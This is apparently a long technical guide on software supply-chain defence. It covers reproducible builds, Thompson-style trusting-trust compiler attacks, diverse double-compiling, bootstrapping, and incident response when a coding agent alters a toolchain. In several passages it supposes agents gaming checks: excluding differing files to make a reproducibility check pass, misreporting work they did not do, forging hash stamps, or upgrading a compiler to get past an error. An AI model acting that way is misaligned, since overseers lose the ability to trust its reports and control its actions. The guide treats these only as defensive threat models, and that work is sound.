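A rebuild could also have exposed the malicious TanStack packages, because the attacker had altered a cache but not the release source. Building the named commit without that cache would have produced packages without the malware. But the mismatch would have stood out only if TanStack's packages normally matched their rebuilds, and among npm packages without provenance, barely half of completed rebuilds match.

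The comparison has to run where the agent can't change it. An agent told to make the reproducibility check pass might exclude the differing file from the comparison, or copy the first artifact instead of building a second. The comparison rules should be kept with the verification policy, outside the repositories the agent can edit.

### Rebuilding everything or only releases

Computer time is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The builds in the nixpkgs study took 14,296 hours, or a little over a minute per package. Dietrich and White ran both their tools on more than 10,000 Python releases using a single Apple computer. The run took about 24 days and produced 1.8 TB of data.

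The larger expense is the staff time spent investigating mismatches. In the study by Solarin and colleagues, finding the cause of a mismatch by hand took 30 to 60 minutes. If a project rebuilt 500 Python packages successfully, and they behaved like those in Dietrich and White's sample, about 400 wouldn't match byte for byte. At 45 minutes each, explaining them all would take 300 hours, with more to do after every update. Dietrich and White also expect engineers to start ignoring alarms if most are harmless.

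Rebuilding only the team's own releases takes much less work. The photo service would need one extra build per release, on a second platform, and its team can fix any differences because it controls the source. But both builds download the same published packages, so if one of those contains something that isn't in its source, both copies of the release will contain it too, and the hashes will match.

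A sensible compromise is to rebuild every release before deployment, then start rebuilding the dependencies that could do the most damage. These include packages that run during the build and packages with compiled parts, although the compiled ones are also the hardest to reproduce. For Debian packages, a team can use the public rebuilders' results. Rebuilding every commit seems excessive, but a nightly build under varied conditions would catch new differences while people still remember what they changed. A small set of core Nix packages that volunteers monitor has stayed above 95% reproducible since 2019, well ahead of the collection as a whole, which suggests that regular checks help.

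Agents could also help diagnose why a rebuilt package differs from the original. Solarin and colleagues had an agent investigate most of their mismatches, but they accepted an explanation only after the agent corrected the suspected cause and the rebuilt package came closer to the original. They don't have to trust the agent's reasoning, because they can repeat the build and compare the files themselves.

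### Packages that don't match

A mismatch alone isn't evidence of an attack. A team can narrow down the cause by building the package twice in its own environment. If the two builds differ, the build probably depends on the clock or on chance. If they match each other but not the published file, the mismatch deserves more attention, because the team may have the wrong commit or tool version, or someone may have altered the published file.

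The next step is to set aside differences that can't affect how the program behaves. Dietrich and White's tool, daleq4py, ignores differences such as those in comments, line endings and the name of a recognised packaging tool. Among rebuilds whose source it could match to the published package, it accepted 60.2% of Macaron's results and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's. In the project with 500 packages, that would leave roughly 100 to 200 for a person to examine instead of 400. The rules need care, because anything they ignore is a place to hide a change. Dietrich and White checked their rules by hand and have no formal proof that the rules are safe. Rules for npm packages must never ignore install scripts, since the unauthorised Cline release added only an install script.

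For the packages that remain, a team has several options:

- Report the cause to the maintainers, or send them a fix.
- Build the package from reviewed source and serve that copy from the team's own mirror. The team then has to rebuild it for every update.
- Accept the published file as a written exception, with a date for checking it again, and keep the diffoscope report for comparison with later versions.
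- Replace the package, if it runs during the build and nobody can explain the difference.

*Kettle* (2026) proposes attested builds for software that can't be reproduced bit for bit. They provide signed evidence about the original build. This evidence is useful when a rebuild is impractical, but the user has to trust whatever produced it.

The most urgent case is a package that used to match and no longer does. Excluding the 2020 pip problem, only 0.6% of nixpkgs packages stopped matching between one snapshot and the next, about four months later. At that rate, a project with 1,000 dependencies would have about six to investigate every four months, few enough for a person to check each before the new version reaches a release build.

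## Checking the compiler itself

Rebuilders that all use the same compiler binary will agree with one another even if somebody has tampered with that binary. A team that distrusts its compiler may not solve the problem by reading the compiler's source and compiling a fresh copy, because it will usually compile that copy with the compiler it already distrusts.

### Why clean source isn't enough

In 1974, Paul Karger and Roger Schell examined the security of Multics, an early operating system, for the US Air Force. They wrote that an intruder could hide a trap door in its PL/I compiler. The compiler was written in PL/I, so the trap door could maintain itself "even when the compiler is recompiled". David A. Wheeler quotes this passage in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005).

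Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea of a compromised compiler famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described a C compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserted a secret way for Thompson to log in whenever the compiler compiled the Unix login program. The second inserted both additions whenever the compiler compiled its own source. Thompson could then delete the additions from the source, and every later version built with the compromised compiler would still contain them.

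Suppose the photo service's team suspects, correctly, that its GCC 14 binary contains hidden code. The team reads all of GCC's source, finds nothing wrong and compiles it with that binary. The binary detects that it is compiling GCC and adds the hidden code to the new compiler, even though the reviewed source is clean. Compiling again with the new compiler gives the same result. GCC's self-test doesn't help either. It has the compiler compile itself repeatedly and checks that the results stop changing, so a tampered compiler that copies itself accurately will pass.

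The attack can fail by accident. If the compiler's source changes enough, the hidden code may no longer recognise it, and the next version will be clean. Wheeler doesn't think defenders can count on this.

Thompson tried his compiler on another group at Bell Labs, and the group noticed the compiler growing. Wheeler, on his web page about the attack, corrects the long-accepted story that nobody there noticed. In 2021, Thompson explained that a bug had made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group experimented until the hidden code stopped working, perhaps without ever learning what it was. A careful attacker wouldn't leave a sign as obvious as this growth.

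### Build tools that aren't compilers

Programs other than compilers can do this too. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used `strip`, a small tool that removes symbols and other unneeded information from finished programs. Nix's package collection starts its builds from about twenty prebuilt programs, and the researchers altered only `strip`. Each altered copy of `strip` then altered the next one, even though the next one was built from clean source code.

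The researchers built a complete graphical installer this way. Of its 3,791 programs that could run from the command line, 3,790 carried their harmless marker. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip `strip`. No package failed to build and no functional test failed. The researchers deliberately made the marker easy to see, whereas a real attacker would have hidden it.

Rebuilding with the same twenty programs would miss the change. Checking only the compiler would also miss it, because `strip` runs after the compiler finishes. So before it starts, a team has to decide which programs to check.

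### How diverse double-compiling works

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) uses a second compiler to check the first. Henry Spencer proposed it in a few sentences on a mailing list in 1998, and Wheeler named it, worked out the details and tested it.

The simplest case is a compiler that compiles itself. Let A be the suspect binary, S the source it supposedly came from, and T an independent compiler. Write c(S, X) for the file that compiler X produces from source S. The procedure is:

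1. Check that A regenerates itself, so that c(S, A) = A.
2. Compile S with T. The result is stage 1 = c(S, T).
3. Compile S again, using stage 1 as the compiler. The result is stage 2 = c(S, stage 1).
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will normally differ from A. Suppose that A is a 2 MB program and that T writes long-winded machine code, so stage 1 comes out at 3 MB. The two files look nothing alike, but they are both translations of S, so both should follow the procedure that S describes. Stage 1 may be slower than A, but given the same input it should produce the same output. When both compile S, each should therefore produce the same 2 MB file:

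stage 2 = c(S, stage 1) = c(S, A) = A

The last step in that line is the regeneration check. A team that skips it can't tell whether a later mismatch means anything. For example, a compiler that stores the time of day in its output would fail the check before T was involved.

Suppose A contains hidden code. It still passes the regeneration check, because it adds the same code to its copy. But nobody runs A in steps 2 and 3, so A can't put its hidden code into stage 1 or stage 2, and the final comparison fails.

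Many compilers are built with an older version of themselves or with a different compiler. For these, T first compiles the source of that compiler, called the parent, and the result compiles S. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) covers this general case and gives a formal proof, but somebody has to review the parent's source as well.

### What has to be true

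Wheeler's proof depends on a few assumptions:

- T, the comparison program and the machines used for the test contain nothing that would affect this particular test.
- T gives every construct in S the meaning that S relies on, including any non-standard extensions.
- The compiler that S describes is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.
- Compiler options, libraries and other inputs that affect the result are the same as when A was built.

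The first assumption allows T to be slow, full of bugs or even malicious, provided that none of this changes how it compiles S. T also doesn't have to be deterministic. It can produce code for a different type of processor, which makes it less likely that T and the compiler being checked contain the same attack.

The trusted compiler, T, should share no history with A, the compiler being tested. Ideally, no version of A has ever compiled T, even at the start of T's development. A compiler older than A is also a good choice, because it is unlikely to contain code that recognises A. Wheeler advises getting such a compiler from protected original media, since somebody could have altered an old version on the internet. The test machine should be isolated and run nothing else.

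DDC can also cover tools like `strip`. Wheeler's 2005 paper suggested treating A as a set of programs, up to an entire operating system, and S as the source of all of them. Malka and colleagues' criticism holds for a test that replaces only the compiler. If the test also rebuilds `strip` without using the suspect copy, a hidden change in that copy should cause a mismatch. Few teams will want to rebuild a whole operating system this way.

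### Reading the result

If stage 2 matches A and the assumptions hold, A corresponds to S. That makes S worth reading, but doesn't show that it is safe, because a change that is plainly in the source will pass the test. Wheeler's example is Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2, which quietly inserted telemetry calls into the programs it compiled. The match also applies only to the exact file tested, so anyone with another copy has to compare its hash with that of the tested file.

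A mismatch means either that A contains something that isn't in S, or that one of the assumptions is false. In Wheeler's first experiment, every mismatch came from an ordinary bug or a timestamp.

One successful test doesn't cover later versions. An attacker could add self-reproducing code to the source for a single release, hoping nobody reads it, and remove it in the next. Wheeler recommends repeating DDC for every release. If that is impractical, a team can repeat it periodically, but somebody has to review every source change, including those that a later commit reversed. This matters more when agents commit changes faster than people can read them.

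### The tests on tcc and GCC

For his 2005 demonstration, Wheeler used the Tiny C Compiler (tcc) as A and GCC as T. The first comparison failed, and he had to deal with three problems.

The archive containing tcc's run-time library recorded when each part was compiled, so the comparison used the object files inside it, which have no timestamps.

The next cause took Wheeler much longer to find. tcc mishandled the sign of some numbers when it shortened them to 8 bits, and its own source used this operation to choose between a long and a short form of certain instructions. A tcc compiled by GCC therefore chose the short form, while a tcc compiled by itself chose the long one. Both forms do the same thing when run, so ordinary use hadn't revealed the problem. tcc's developers had already listed the bug in a to-do file, but he found the file only after tracking down the bug.

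The remaining difference came from how tcc stored the number 0.0. One format needed 10 bytes, but tcc set aside 12 and never filled the other two, so their contents depended on the environment. After Wheeler changed tcc's source to avoid both bugs, stage 2 and A matched exactly.

In 2009, Wheeler added tests of two small Lisp compilers and GCC. DDC detected a deliberate trusting-trust attack in one of the Lisp compilers. GCC was harder, and several approaches that Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, expected to work failed. The obstacles Wheeler lists are the directory for the results, an obsolete way of calling the `tail` command, and a support library called libiberty. They eventually got DDC to work on GCC, which shows that the method can handle a large compiler in real use.

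### Go, Java and automated tests

Much of the later work has come from students. Yrjan Skrimstad's 2018 master's thesis applied DDC to the Go compiler and combined it with reproducible builds. In 2023, Niklas Rosencrantz demonstrated both an attack and the defence on cryptocurrency software.

Finding T can be hard, as it is for Java, whose standard compiler, `javac`, is written in Java. In *DDC4j*, Nyberg and Lundell found that version 21 of `javac` was deterministic enough for the test, but that the main alternative, Eclipse's compiler, didn't work as T. Writing their own compiler would have been too complex, so they turned to a series of compilers in GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, that starts from C++ and eventually builds `javac`.

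*Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment* (Christensen) automates DDC to run on a CI server. The system gives S to two compilers, without assuming that either is trustworthy, and compares both final results with a third. The project has released a tcc package built this way. Automation makes it practical to repeat the test for every release, though tcc is much easier to test than GCC.

The most practical use of diverse double-compiling (DDC) so far involves GNU Mes, a small C compiler used to build larger ones. Developers rebuilt it with three major versions of GCC on Guix, Nix and Debian, and later with tcc, and got identical files every time. Wheeler believes this was the first public use of DDC on a binary outside his own work. He also notes that the test was limited, because the three GCC versions are closely related and the systems share many components.

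### Starting from a few hundred bytes

A team can also avoid the suspect compiler by starting with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, using it to build a slightly larger program, and continuing until they have a modern compiler. This is called bootstrapping, and the prebuilt program at the start is called the seed.

The sizes in the table come from *Nine rungs from 299 bytes to a compiler*, a page on the website of Helix, a small programming language. The first seven steps it describes come from existing bootstrap projects.

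| Program | Size in bytes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | 299 | Turns typed hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 | 622 | Adds one-letter labels for places in the program |
| hex2 | 1,519 | Adds longer labels and joins pieces of code |
| catm | 299 | Joins files |
| M0 | 1,684 | Lets people write instructions as words |
| cc_amd64 | 17,976 | Compiles a minimal form of C |
| M2-Planet | 200,561 | Compiles a fuller form of C |

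Stage0, the project behind the smallest of these programs, provides the tools to build Mes. Mes then compiles tcc, and tcc compiles an old version of GCC that can build newer ones. Modern GCC is written in C++, so it needs a C++ compiler. *Build Distribution for Maintaining the Famous GCC 4.7* (Reiche, 2024) explains that developers still maintain version 4.7 because it is the last one that needs only a C compiler.

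This now works for a complete toolchain. According to Malka and colleagues, Guix starts from a seed of a few hundred bytes and builds everything above it from human-readable source. A related project, live-bootstrap, had reached GCC 13 by November 2023, according to a mailing list post by Andrius Štikonas that month. The process was automatic on x86 processors, but support for other processors is less complete.

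Even with a tiny seed, Helix's users still have to trust the operating system, shell, processor and memory, among other things listed on the project's page. The project used GCC to check one step of its chain by DDC, and the two results matched. Nobody outside the project has reproduced the result yet.

### Bootstrapping compared with DDC

Štikonas argued that bootstrapping makes DDC unnecessary, because a team that has built a compiler from a readable seed can use that compiler and has nothing left to compare. Another participant replied that bootstraps have other dependencies, so DDC still makes sense. Both seem right, but Štikonas's argument applies only if the team uses the compiler it bootstrapped. Most people use one that a distributor built, and bootstrapping another copy doesn't show whether the distributor's is clean.

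DDC needs only a few compilations, but somebody has to find a suitable T and then explain any mismatch, which took Wheeler a lot of work even for tcc. Bootstrapping needs people to maintain a long series of old programs, each of which has to keep building on current machines, but it doesn't need a second compiler or a bit-for-bit match. A team can avoid most of the bootstrapping work by using a distribution that already does it. Bootstrapping may therefore be less work for a team that doesn't mind changing distributions, and DDC is better for checking a compiler that the team has to keep.

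The methods can also be combined. A reader commenting on LWN's *Compiling Rust with GCC* (2022) suggests bootstrapping a compiler by hand and then using it as T. A compiler built this way has a history that is unusually easy to check.

Neither method makes the source easier to review. dvdeug (2021) noted in a comment on LWN's *Bootstrappable builds* that GCC's source was more than 200 MB even without the documentation and the parts for other languages. Nobody on an ordinary development team will read that, so the team relies on GCC's own reviewers.

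### Tampered tools that don't reproduce themselves

Attackers have often altered development tools, but the best-known cases are simpler than Thompson's attack.

| Case | What happened | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| XcodeGhost (2015) | Developers installed counterfeit copies of Xcode, Apple's development software, which added malicious code to their apps | Installing the genuine Xcode and rebuilding the apps |
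| ShadowHammer (disclosed in 2019) | A one-line change made a development tool use a false library with a similar name | Reinstalling the tool and rebuilding the programs |
| W32/Induc (2009) | A virus altered installations of the Delphi compiler, which then infected every program they compiled | Reinstalling Delphi and removing the infected programs |
| Trusting-trust attack | A compiler adds hidden code to every later version it compiles | Using a compiler with an independent history |

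XcodeGhost, which spread through modified copies of Xcode, infected WeChat, Angry Birds 2 and, by one security company's estimate, more than 4,000 apps in all. Apple's own version was clean, so affected developers could replace their copies with it and did not need diverse double-compiling (DDC).

W32/Induc comes closer because it spread through a compiler. But it spread from infected programs to Delphi installations, without anyone having to compile Delphi's own source. A clean copy of Delphi would therefore stay clean unless an infected program ran on the same machine.

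Wheeler's page also repeats one account of what sounds like the full attack. The programmer Mike Stute described a university computer on which a former student had altered the compiler so that it added a secret password to the login program, and recompiling the compiler didn't help. This is weak evidence because it is one person's recollection on a question-and-answer site, though nothing about it is technically implausible.

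### What agents change

If an agent replaces a compiler by accident or as a shortcut, the change won't reproduce itself. A self-reproducing attack needs code written for that purpose, and there is no public case of an agent writing it. Wheeler estimated in 2005 that one knowledgeable person could develop such an attack in their spare time. Coding agents probably reduce that effort, so access to the compiler binary is now the main obstacle. The limits on write access that stop accidents are therefore also the most useful defence against a deliberate attack.

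Some researchers have applied Thompson's question to the agents themselves. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) considers agents that modify their own code. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) compares a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to a compiler binary. People can't read either, and a compromise in the weights could affect every program the agent writes. The paper recommends using a fixed model version and keeping full logs of each run. DDC has no direct equivalent for weights, because they have no source code that could be compiled to reproduce them.

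Agents also make it much easier to write a compiler. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote one in Rust over two weeks in early 2026. The compiler cost just under $20,000, has about 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux kernel. A new compiler like this could help teams that can't find a suitable T, as Nyberg and Lundell couldn't for Java. An attacker who altered A before the new compiler existed couldn't have prepared for it.

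Nobody appears to have published a DDC that uses an AI-written compiler as T. Claude's compiler shows some of the difficulties.

Claude's compiler wasn't developed entirely independently of GCC. When the agents were working on the Linux kernel, Carlini's test program compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the agents looked for the fault in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. This could have led them to copy GCC's mistakes, and diverse double-compiling (DDC) could miss a shared mistake. The agents are much less likely to have copied a hidden attack, because they saw only whether the kernel worked.

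The tools around it are a more serious problem. The compiler's own assembler and linker were still unreliable, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. If GCC's tools are under suspicion, the test isn't independent. The compiler is also written in Rust, and the usual Rust compiler relies on LLVM, a large C++ library that may have been compiled with GCC. A team could reduce this risk by building T on a different system, with tools unrelated to the suspect compiler.

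The model that writes T could also link it to the compiler under test. It probably learned from the public source of GCC and other compilers, so its code may resemble theirs. If the same model also maintains S, one fault or compromise could affect both T and S. The people running DDC can at least read T's source, and they should use a different model for T than for S.

As long as T compiles S correctly, its general accuracy matters less than its independence. Regehr (2026) cites tests in which Claude's compiler got 14 of 101 programs from one random generator wrong, and 5 of 101 from another. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that it handled correct C well but detected errors poorly, which hardly matters here because S should already be correct. If T miscompiles S, the usual result is a crash or a mismatch, which wastes time but doesn't make a tampered compiler look clean. Newer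 models would probably write a better compiler.

Claude's compiler accepts only C, so it couldn't compile modern GCC directly. It would have to build GCC 4.7 first and use that to build newer versions, and every version in between would become part of T.

Rinard (2026) presents a promising alternative, Axon, a compiler that Claude Code wrote along with machine-checked proofs that the code it generates is correct. Wheeler had suggested that a small compiler with such a proof would make an ideal T. To serve as T, Axon would still have to accept the language S is written in, and its users would have to trust the proof checker and the tools that turn Axon into a running program.

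### When a team needs DDC

The photo service's team doesn't need to run DDC itself. If an agent changes GCC 14 on a laptop or in a container, the distributor's copy is unaffected. The team can download that copy again on a clean machine, check its signature and hash, and install it. This removes even a self-reproducing change, because the altered compiler isn't used to build the new copy. Recompiling GCC with the altered compiler would not be safe, since it could put the change back.

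DDC is worthwhile when there is no clean copy of the compiler to restore. This can happen at a company that maintains its own version of a compiler and builds each release with the previous one. If an agent had write access to the machine that built those releases, a hidden change could have passed from one to the next. DDC is also worthwhile for anyone who publishes compilers for other people, and for a team with reason to think that the distributor's build system was compromised.

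If a company in that position still has a protected copy of the last release it built before agents had access, it can use that copy to rebuild the later releases from reviewed source. This is simpler than DDC, but the company then has to trust the old release. Using an unrelated compiler as T gives stronger evidence.

Most teams would benefit more if someone else ran DDC for them. Wheeler proposed that trusted organisations run it on each compiler release and publish the hashes of the binaries that pass. A team could then check its compiler in seconds by comparing hashes. GCC would be an obvious first candidate, but in November 2023 Martin Monperrus, who co-wrote the `strip` study, was still asking on a mailing list whether anyone had a ready-to-use DDC for it.

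## Finding and repairing a changed toolchain

Suppose a nightly check on one of the photo service's CI machines finds that the program that `gcc` runs has changed since the day before. An agent had spent the day on that machine repairing a failed build. It may have upgraded the compiler to get past an error, or a package it installed may have replaced the file. The team knows about the change only because someone had recorded the compiler's hash and stored it where the agent couldn't access it.

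### What to record beforehand

The best time to make the record is when the team prepares a machine image, before any agent has used it. A standard program such as `sha256sum` can hash every file in a folder. Hashing the tools alone isn't enough, because an agent can redirect a build without changing them.

| What to record | Change it reveals |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the compiler, assembler, linker, `strip` and system libraries | An edited or replaced tool |
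| A full list of the files in those folders | An added file |
| The `PATH`, and the file that each tool's name leads to | A different compiler placed ahead of the real one |
| Startup files, and settings for the package manager, Git and the build cache | A redirected registry, or an extra program that Git starts |
| The agent's instructions, permissions and hooks (commands that run automatically) | An instruction that would repeat the damage in the next run |

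Modification times are no substitute for hashes, since an account that can change a file can usually reset its time as well.

If somebody altered the machine before the team recorded its hashes, the record will contain the altered hashes. The team should therefore also calculate the compiler's hash on another machine, from the distributor's signed package, and check that the two hashes match. The team also needs to make a new record after each approved upgrade. Otherwise, every upgrade will raise an alarm, and people will learn to ignore the alarms.

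The record belongs on a separate machine or storage service, under an account that no agent or build job uses, rather than in a repository that agents can push to. Logs need the same protection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies wrote, calls for ongoing visibility into agents' actions. According to a summary on jcmunera.pages.dev, the guidance also recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs.

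### Why the agent's account shouldn't run the check

A checker that runs under the agent's account can catch accidental changes, but the agent can edit the checker, the stored hashes or the `PATH` that determines which `sha256sum` runs. Asking the agent to run the check is even less reliable, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done.

It's safer to copy the machine's disk and have a second machine hash the copy with its own tools. An agent with administrator rights on the first machine can't change the result unless it can also reach the second machine or the record.

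*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, a program that applies hash checks to the files that steer an agent, such as its instructions and permissions. Rel(AI)Build keeps a SHA-256 hash of each approved file. When it installs a file, it recalculates the hash and stops if the two differ. It then lists what it installed in its own lockfile and stamps the lockfile with an HMAC, a hash calculated from the content and a key. Without the key, nobody can make a valid stamp for an altered lockfile.

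By default, Rel(AI)Build derives the key from the lockfile's location on the machine. Any process running as the same user can read the key and forge the stamp, as Madatha acknowledges. The default stamp therefore detects accidents such as a bad merge, but doesn't protect against an agent that forges the stamp to pass the check. A signing key held by the organisation would solve this, but Rel(AI)Build doesn't support one yet.

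The program's audit log has a similar weakness. Madatha calls it "hash-chained", which normally means each entry's hash also covers the entry before it, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. But the verification procedure printed in the paper hashes each line separately and uses no key. A process that can write to the log could delete a line, or edit one and recalculate its hash, and the log would still pass verification.

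In tests, the installation check caught all 10 files that Madatha had altered. According to the paper, this shows only that a hash check detects a changed hash. The paper's survey of public repositories may be more useful to a defender. Of 6,145 agent configuration files, 58% had only one commit, so nobody had revised them since adding them. Alerting on any change to these files should therefore produce few false alarms.

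### What the package managers can verify

Most package systems have a command that sounds as if it would find an altered package, but some never look at the installed files.

| Command | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `npm audit signatures` | The registry's signatures, and any provenance, for the installed versions | Edits to files in `node_modules` |
| `pnpm store status` | Whether packages have changed since pnpm unpacked them | A package that was bad when it arrived |
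| `pip check` | Whether the installed packages' requirements are compatible | Every change to a file's contents |
| `go mod verify` | Whether downloaded Go modules still match the hashes saved at download | A change to both a module and its saved hash |
| `dpkg --verify` (Debian), `rpm --verify` (Red Hat) | Installed system files against the local package database | Tools installed some other way, and changes to the database |
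| `nix-store --verify --check-contents` | Files in the Nix store against Nix's database | Anything outside the store, and changes to the database |

`pip check` is the easiest command to misread, because it doesn't check whether installed files have changed. pip saves a hash for most of the files it installs but has no command to compare the files with those hashes. Cargo checks a package's archive when downloading it but has no command to check the unpacked source afterwards.

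A passed check is weaker evidence than a failed one, because several of these commands rely on hashes stored on the same machine. For the photo service, a better test is to run `npm ci --ignore-scripts` in a clean container from a reviewed lockfile, then compare the new `node_modules` with the suspect one. Files that a build step created will differ and need to be checked separately.

### How long sampling can miss a change

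The hash record can't reveal a change to a tool that nobody thought to include. Independent rebuilds can, but a team that builds many times a day may want to rebuild only some of its output. Suppose it picks each build for rebuilding with probability *f*, and a changed tool affects every build. The chance of skipping any one build is 1 − *f*, so the chance of missing the change after *n* builds is:

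(1 − f)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.05 and *n* = 60, the chance of missing the change is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Rebuilding 1% of builds would leave a 55% chance, and rebuilding 10% would leave about 0.2%. At 5%, the first affected build to be rebuilt is, on average, the twentieth. A team that builds ten times a day reaches 60 builds in six days, but a team that builds once a week needs more than a year, so it should rebuild everything.

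The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The change affects every build. If it affects only a share *a*, the formula becomes (1 − *af*)ⁿ. With *a* = 0.1, the chance of missing it after 60 builds rises from 4.6% to 74%.
- The choices are random and independent, and the agent can't predict them. It helps to choose after the build has finished.
- The rebuild uses none of the changed tools or caches.
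- The software normally reproduces exactly, so a mismatch stands out, and somebody investigates it.

Rebuilding every twentieth build would be certain to catch a change within 20 builds if the change affected all of them. But anyone who knew the schedule could avoid altering those builds, so random selection is better against a deliberate change.

### Stopping the run and keeping the evidence

After an alarm, the team should stop the run, preserve the evidence, compare the machine with the record, work out which artifacts are affected, rebuild them from a clean environment, replace credentials, and only then restart. Some of the credential work has to happen earlier, as explained below.

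The team should stop the agent by pausing its machine and cutting the machine's network connection. Many agent containers delete themselves when they stop, which destroys the evidence, so the team needs a setting that keeps a container after an alarm. The team should also disable the agent's account on every system it can log in to and hold back any release from that machine.

Someone needs the authority to take these steps. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, advises organisations to decide in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and to have written procedures for the most common incidents. A changed compiler is uncommon, but the procedure for it fits on a page and is better written before an incident than during one.

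The team then copies the disk and, if possible, the memory, along with the agent's session log and the logs of the CI server, mirror and cache. Logs of outgoing network traffic are especially useful because they can show whether a program sent secrets to an unfamiliar server. GitHub has a feature in technical preview that logs this traffic for its CI jobs. The team should not ask the agent to repair the machine yet, because each new command may overwrite evidence.

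Next, a clean machine compares the copied disk with the record and lists every difference, including those that didn't trigger the alarm. If the new `gcc` has the same hash as a version the distributor published, the agent probably made an unapproved upgrade. If it matches no published version, the team should assume, until it finds another explanation, that somebody else's code ran on the original machine.

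### Which artifacts are affected

Every artifact built since the last successful check is suspect. Suppose the photo service's machine passed at 02:00 on Monday, failed at 02:00 on Tuesday, and ran 14 builds in between. Three of those builds stored compiled files in a shared cache, and six builds on other machines restored those files. The team now has 20 suspect builds. An agent can change file timestamps, so provenance records are a more reliable way to narrow down when the toolchain changed, as long as they name the machine and the cache entries each build used.

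The team can then rebuild all 20 artifacts on a clean machine and compare the results with the originals. Where a build normally produces identical output each time, the team clears the artifact if it matches its rebuild, and otherwise withdraws it and deploys the clean version. If one of the 20 was itself a build tool, the team also needs to rebuild and compare everything that tool produced.

Malicious packages can also survive in an organisation's artifact repository, and a cleaned machine may then install them again. On 31 March 2026, attackers published two versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, that pulled in a malicious dependency. In *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA tells organisations to look for cached copies in their artifact repositories and to return affected environments to a known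 safe state. In its earlier alert on the Shai-Hulud worm, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), CISA also recommends checking for affected packages nested inside other dependencies.

### Rebuilding the machine and replacing credentials

Uninstalling a bad package isn't enough, because its code may already have changed something else. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the malware in the TanStack packages made changes to the settings of editors and coding agents that survive an uninstall. An agent started with altered settings could bring the malware back. The safest repair is to discard the machine, build a new one from the approved image, and restore only reviewed source. The company may also need diverse double-compiling if it builds a compiler with that compiler's previous version.

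Cancelling an install may not protect credentials. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) describes a 2026 campaign in which malicious packages stole credentials even when someone cancelled the install after its script had started. In its Axios alert, CISA says to replace every secret given to an affected CI job, even if the job's machine no longer exists.

In a 2025 alert, CISA advised replacing developer credentials immediately, but a new token placed on an altered machine can be stolen like the old one. Revoking the old token can also cause damage; according to NewMaxx, the TanStack malware could delete files when someone revoked a token it had stolen. The team should therefore pause and copy the machine, then revoke the old credentials at once, and issue new ones only after the clean machine is ready. Since June 2026, GitHub has let administrators of enterprise accounts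 revoke all of a user's credentials in one step.

One missed credential can let an intruder in after all the others have been replaced. The TanStack malware ran on Grafana Labs' CI machines on 11 May, and the company believed it had replaced every exposed credential, but it had missed one belonging to an automated account. About 60 hours later, an intruder used that credential to change code and then copy the company's repositories. The company learned of this only after receiving a ransom demand. It's safer to replace every secret the machine could reach than only those known to be stolen.

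If the changed compiler is a genuine GCC 14 and the logs show the agent installing it from the distributor, replacing every credential is probably unnecessary, since the official alerts were written for malicious packages. The affected artifacts still need rebuilding because the upgrade was unapproved.

### What to do for three common findings

| | Unexpected package | Changed compiler binary | Cache entry from an unknown run |
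|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Pause the run, and find out whether any of the package's code ran | Pause the machine, and compare the file with the distributor's versions | Stop every job that can restore from the cache |
| Suspect artifacts | Everything built on the machine since the install | Everything compiled since the last successful check | Every build that restored the entry, and anything built from the results |
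| Repair | Remove it from the dependency list, lockfile, mirror and caches, then use a clean machine | Start a clean machine with the approved compiler, and rebuild | Delete the whole cache, remove the run's write access, and rebuild without a cache |
| Credentials | Replace all those within reach if any of its code ran | Replace them unless the file is genuine and the logs explain it | Replace those of every job that restored the entry, unless its contents prove harmless |
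| Restart when | Someone knows why the agent chose it, and the install rules now block it | The new machine matches the record, and the agent can't write to the compiler | Only trusted jobs can write to the new cache |

Deleting the whole cache is a reasonable response to the unknown cache entry, because a run that could write one false entry could probably have written others. The team loses only the time needed to recompile everything.

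### How TanStack repaired its release process

After the attack, TanStack deprecated all 84 malicious versions, had their files removed from npm's servers, and deleted every entry in its GitHub Actions cache, according to devtake. It had to clear the cache because the next release could otherwise have restored the same poisoned files. TanStack also let fewer people push code and admitted that it had lacked an internal alarm for a bad release.

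Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack fixed its workflows and logins, turned off its pnpm and GitHub Actions caches, and planned to let only core maintainers change workflow files. Anderson (2026) adds in *TanStack weighs invitation-only pull requests after supply chain attack* that TanStack now uses pnpm's waiting period for new dependencies. It was also considering accepting pull requests by invitation only, though this could discourage the volunteers who later become maintainers.

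TanStack intends to bring caching back using a step that restores entries without saving new ones. This limits what the job can write, but the job could still restore an entry that someone else had poisoned. TanStack argued that GitHub shouldn't have let outsiders' pull requests share a cache with the project's own branches. Since June 2026, GitHub has limited how less trusted workflows can change a cache that other workflows use. By default, its standard step for fetching source code also refuses outsiders' code in the commonly exploited kinds of workflow.

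### Restarting

A clean machine will go wrong again if the agent gets the same task and the same access. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company restarted its tests with a new package mirror. Before restarting, the photo service's team should be able to explain how the compiler changed and show that the same action now fails, for example by attempting the write from the agent's account.

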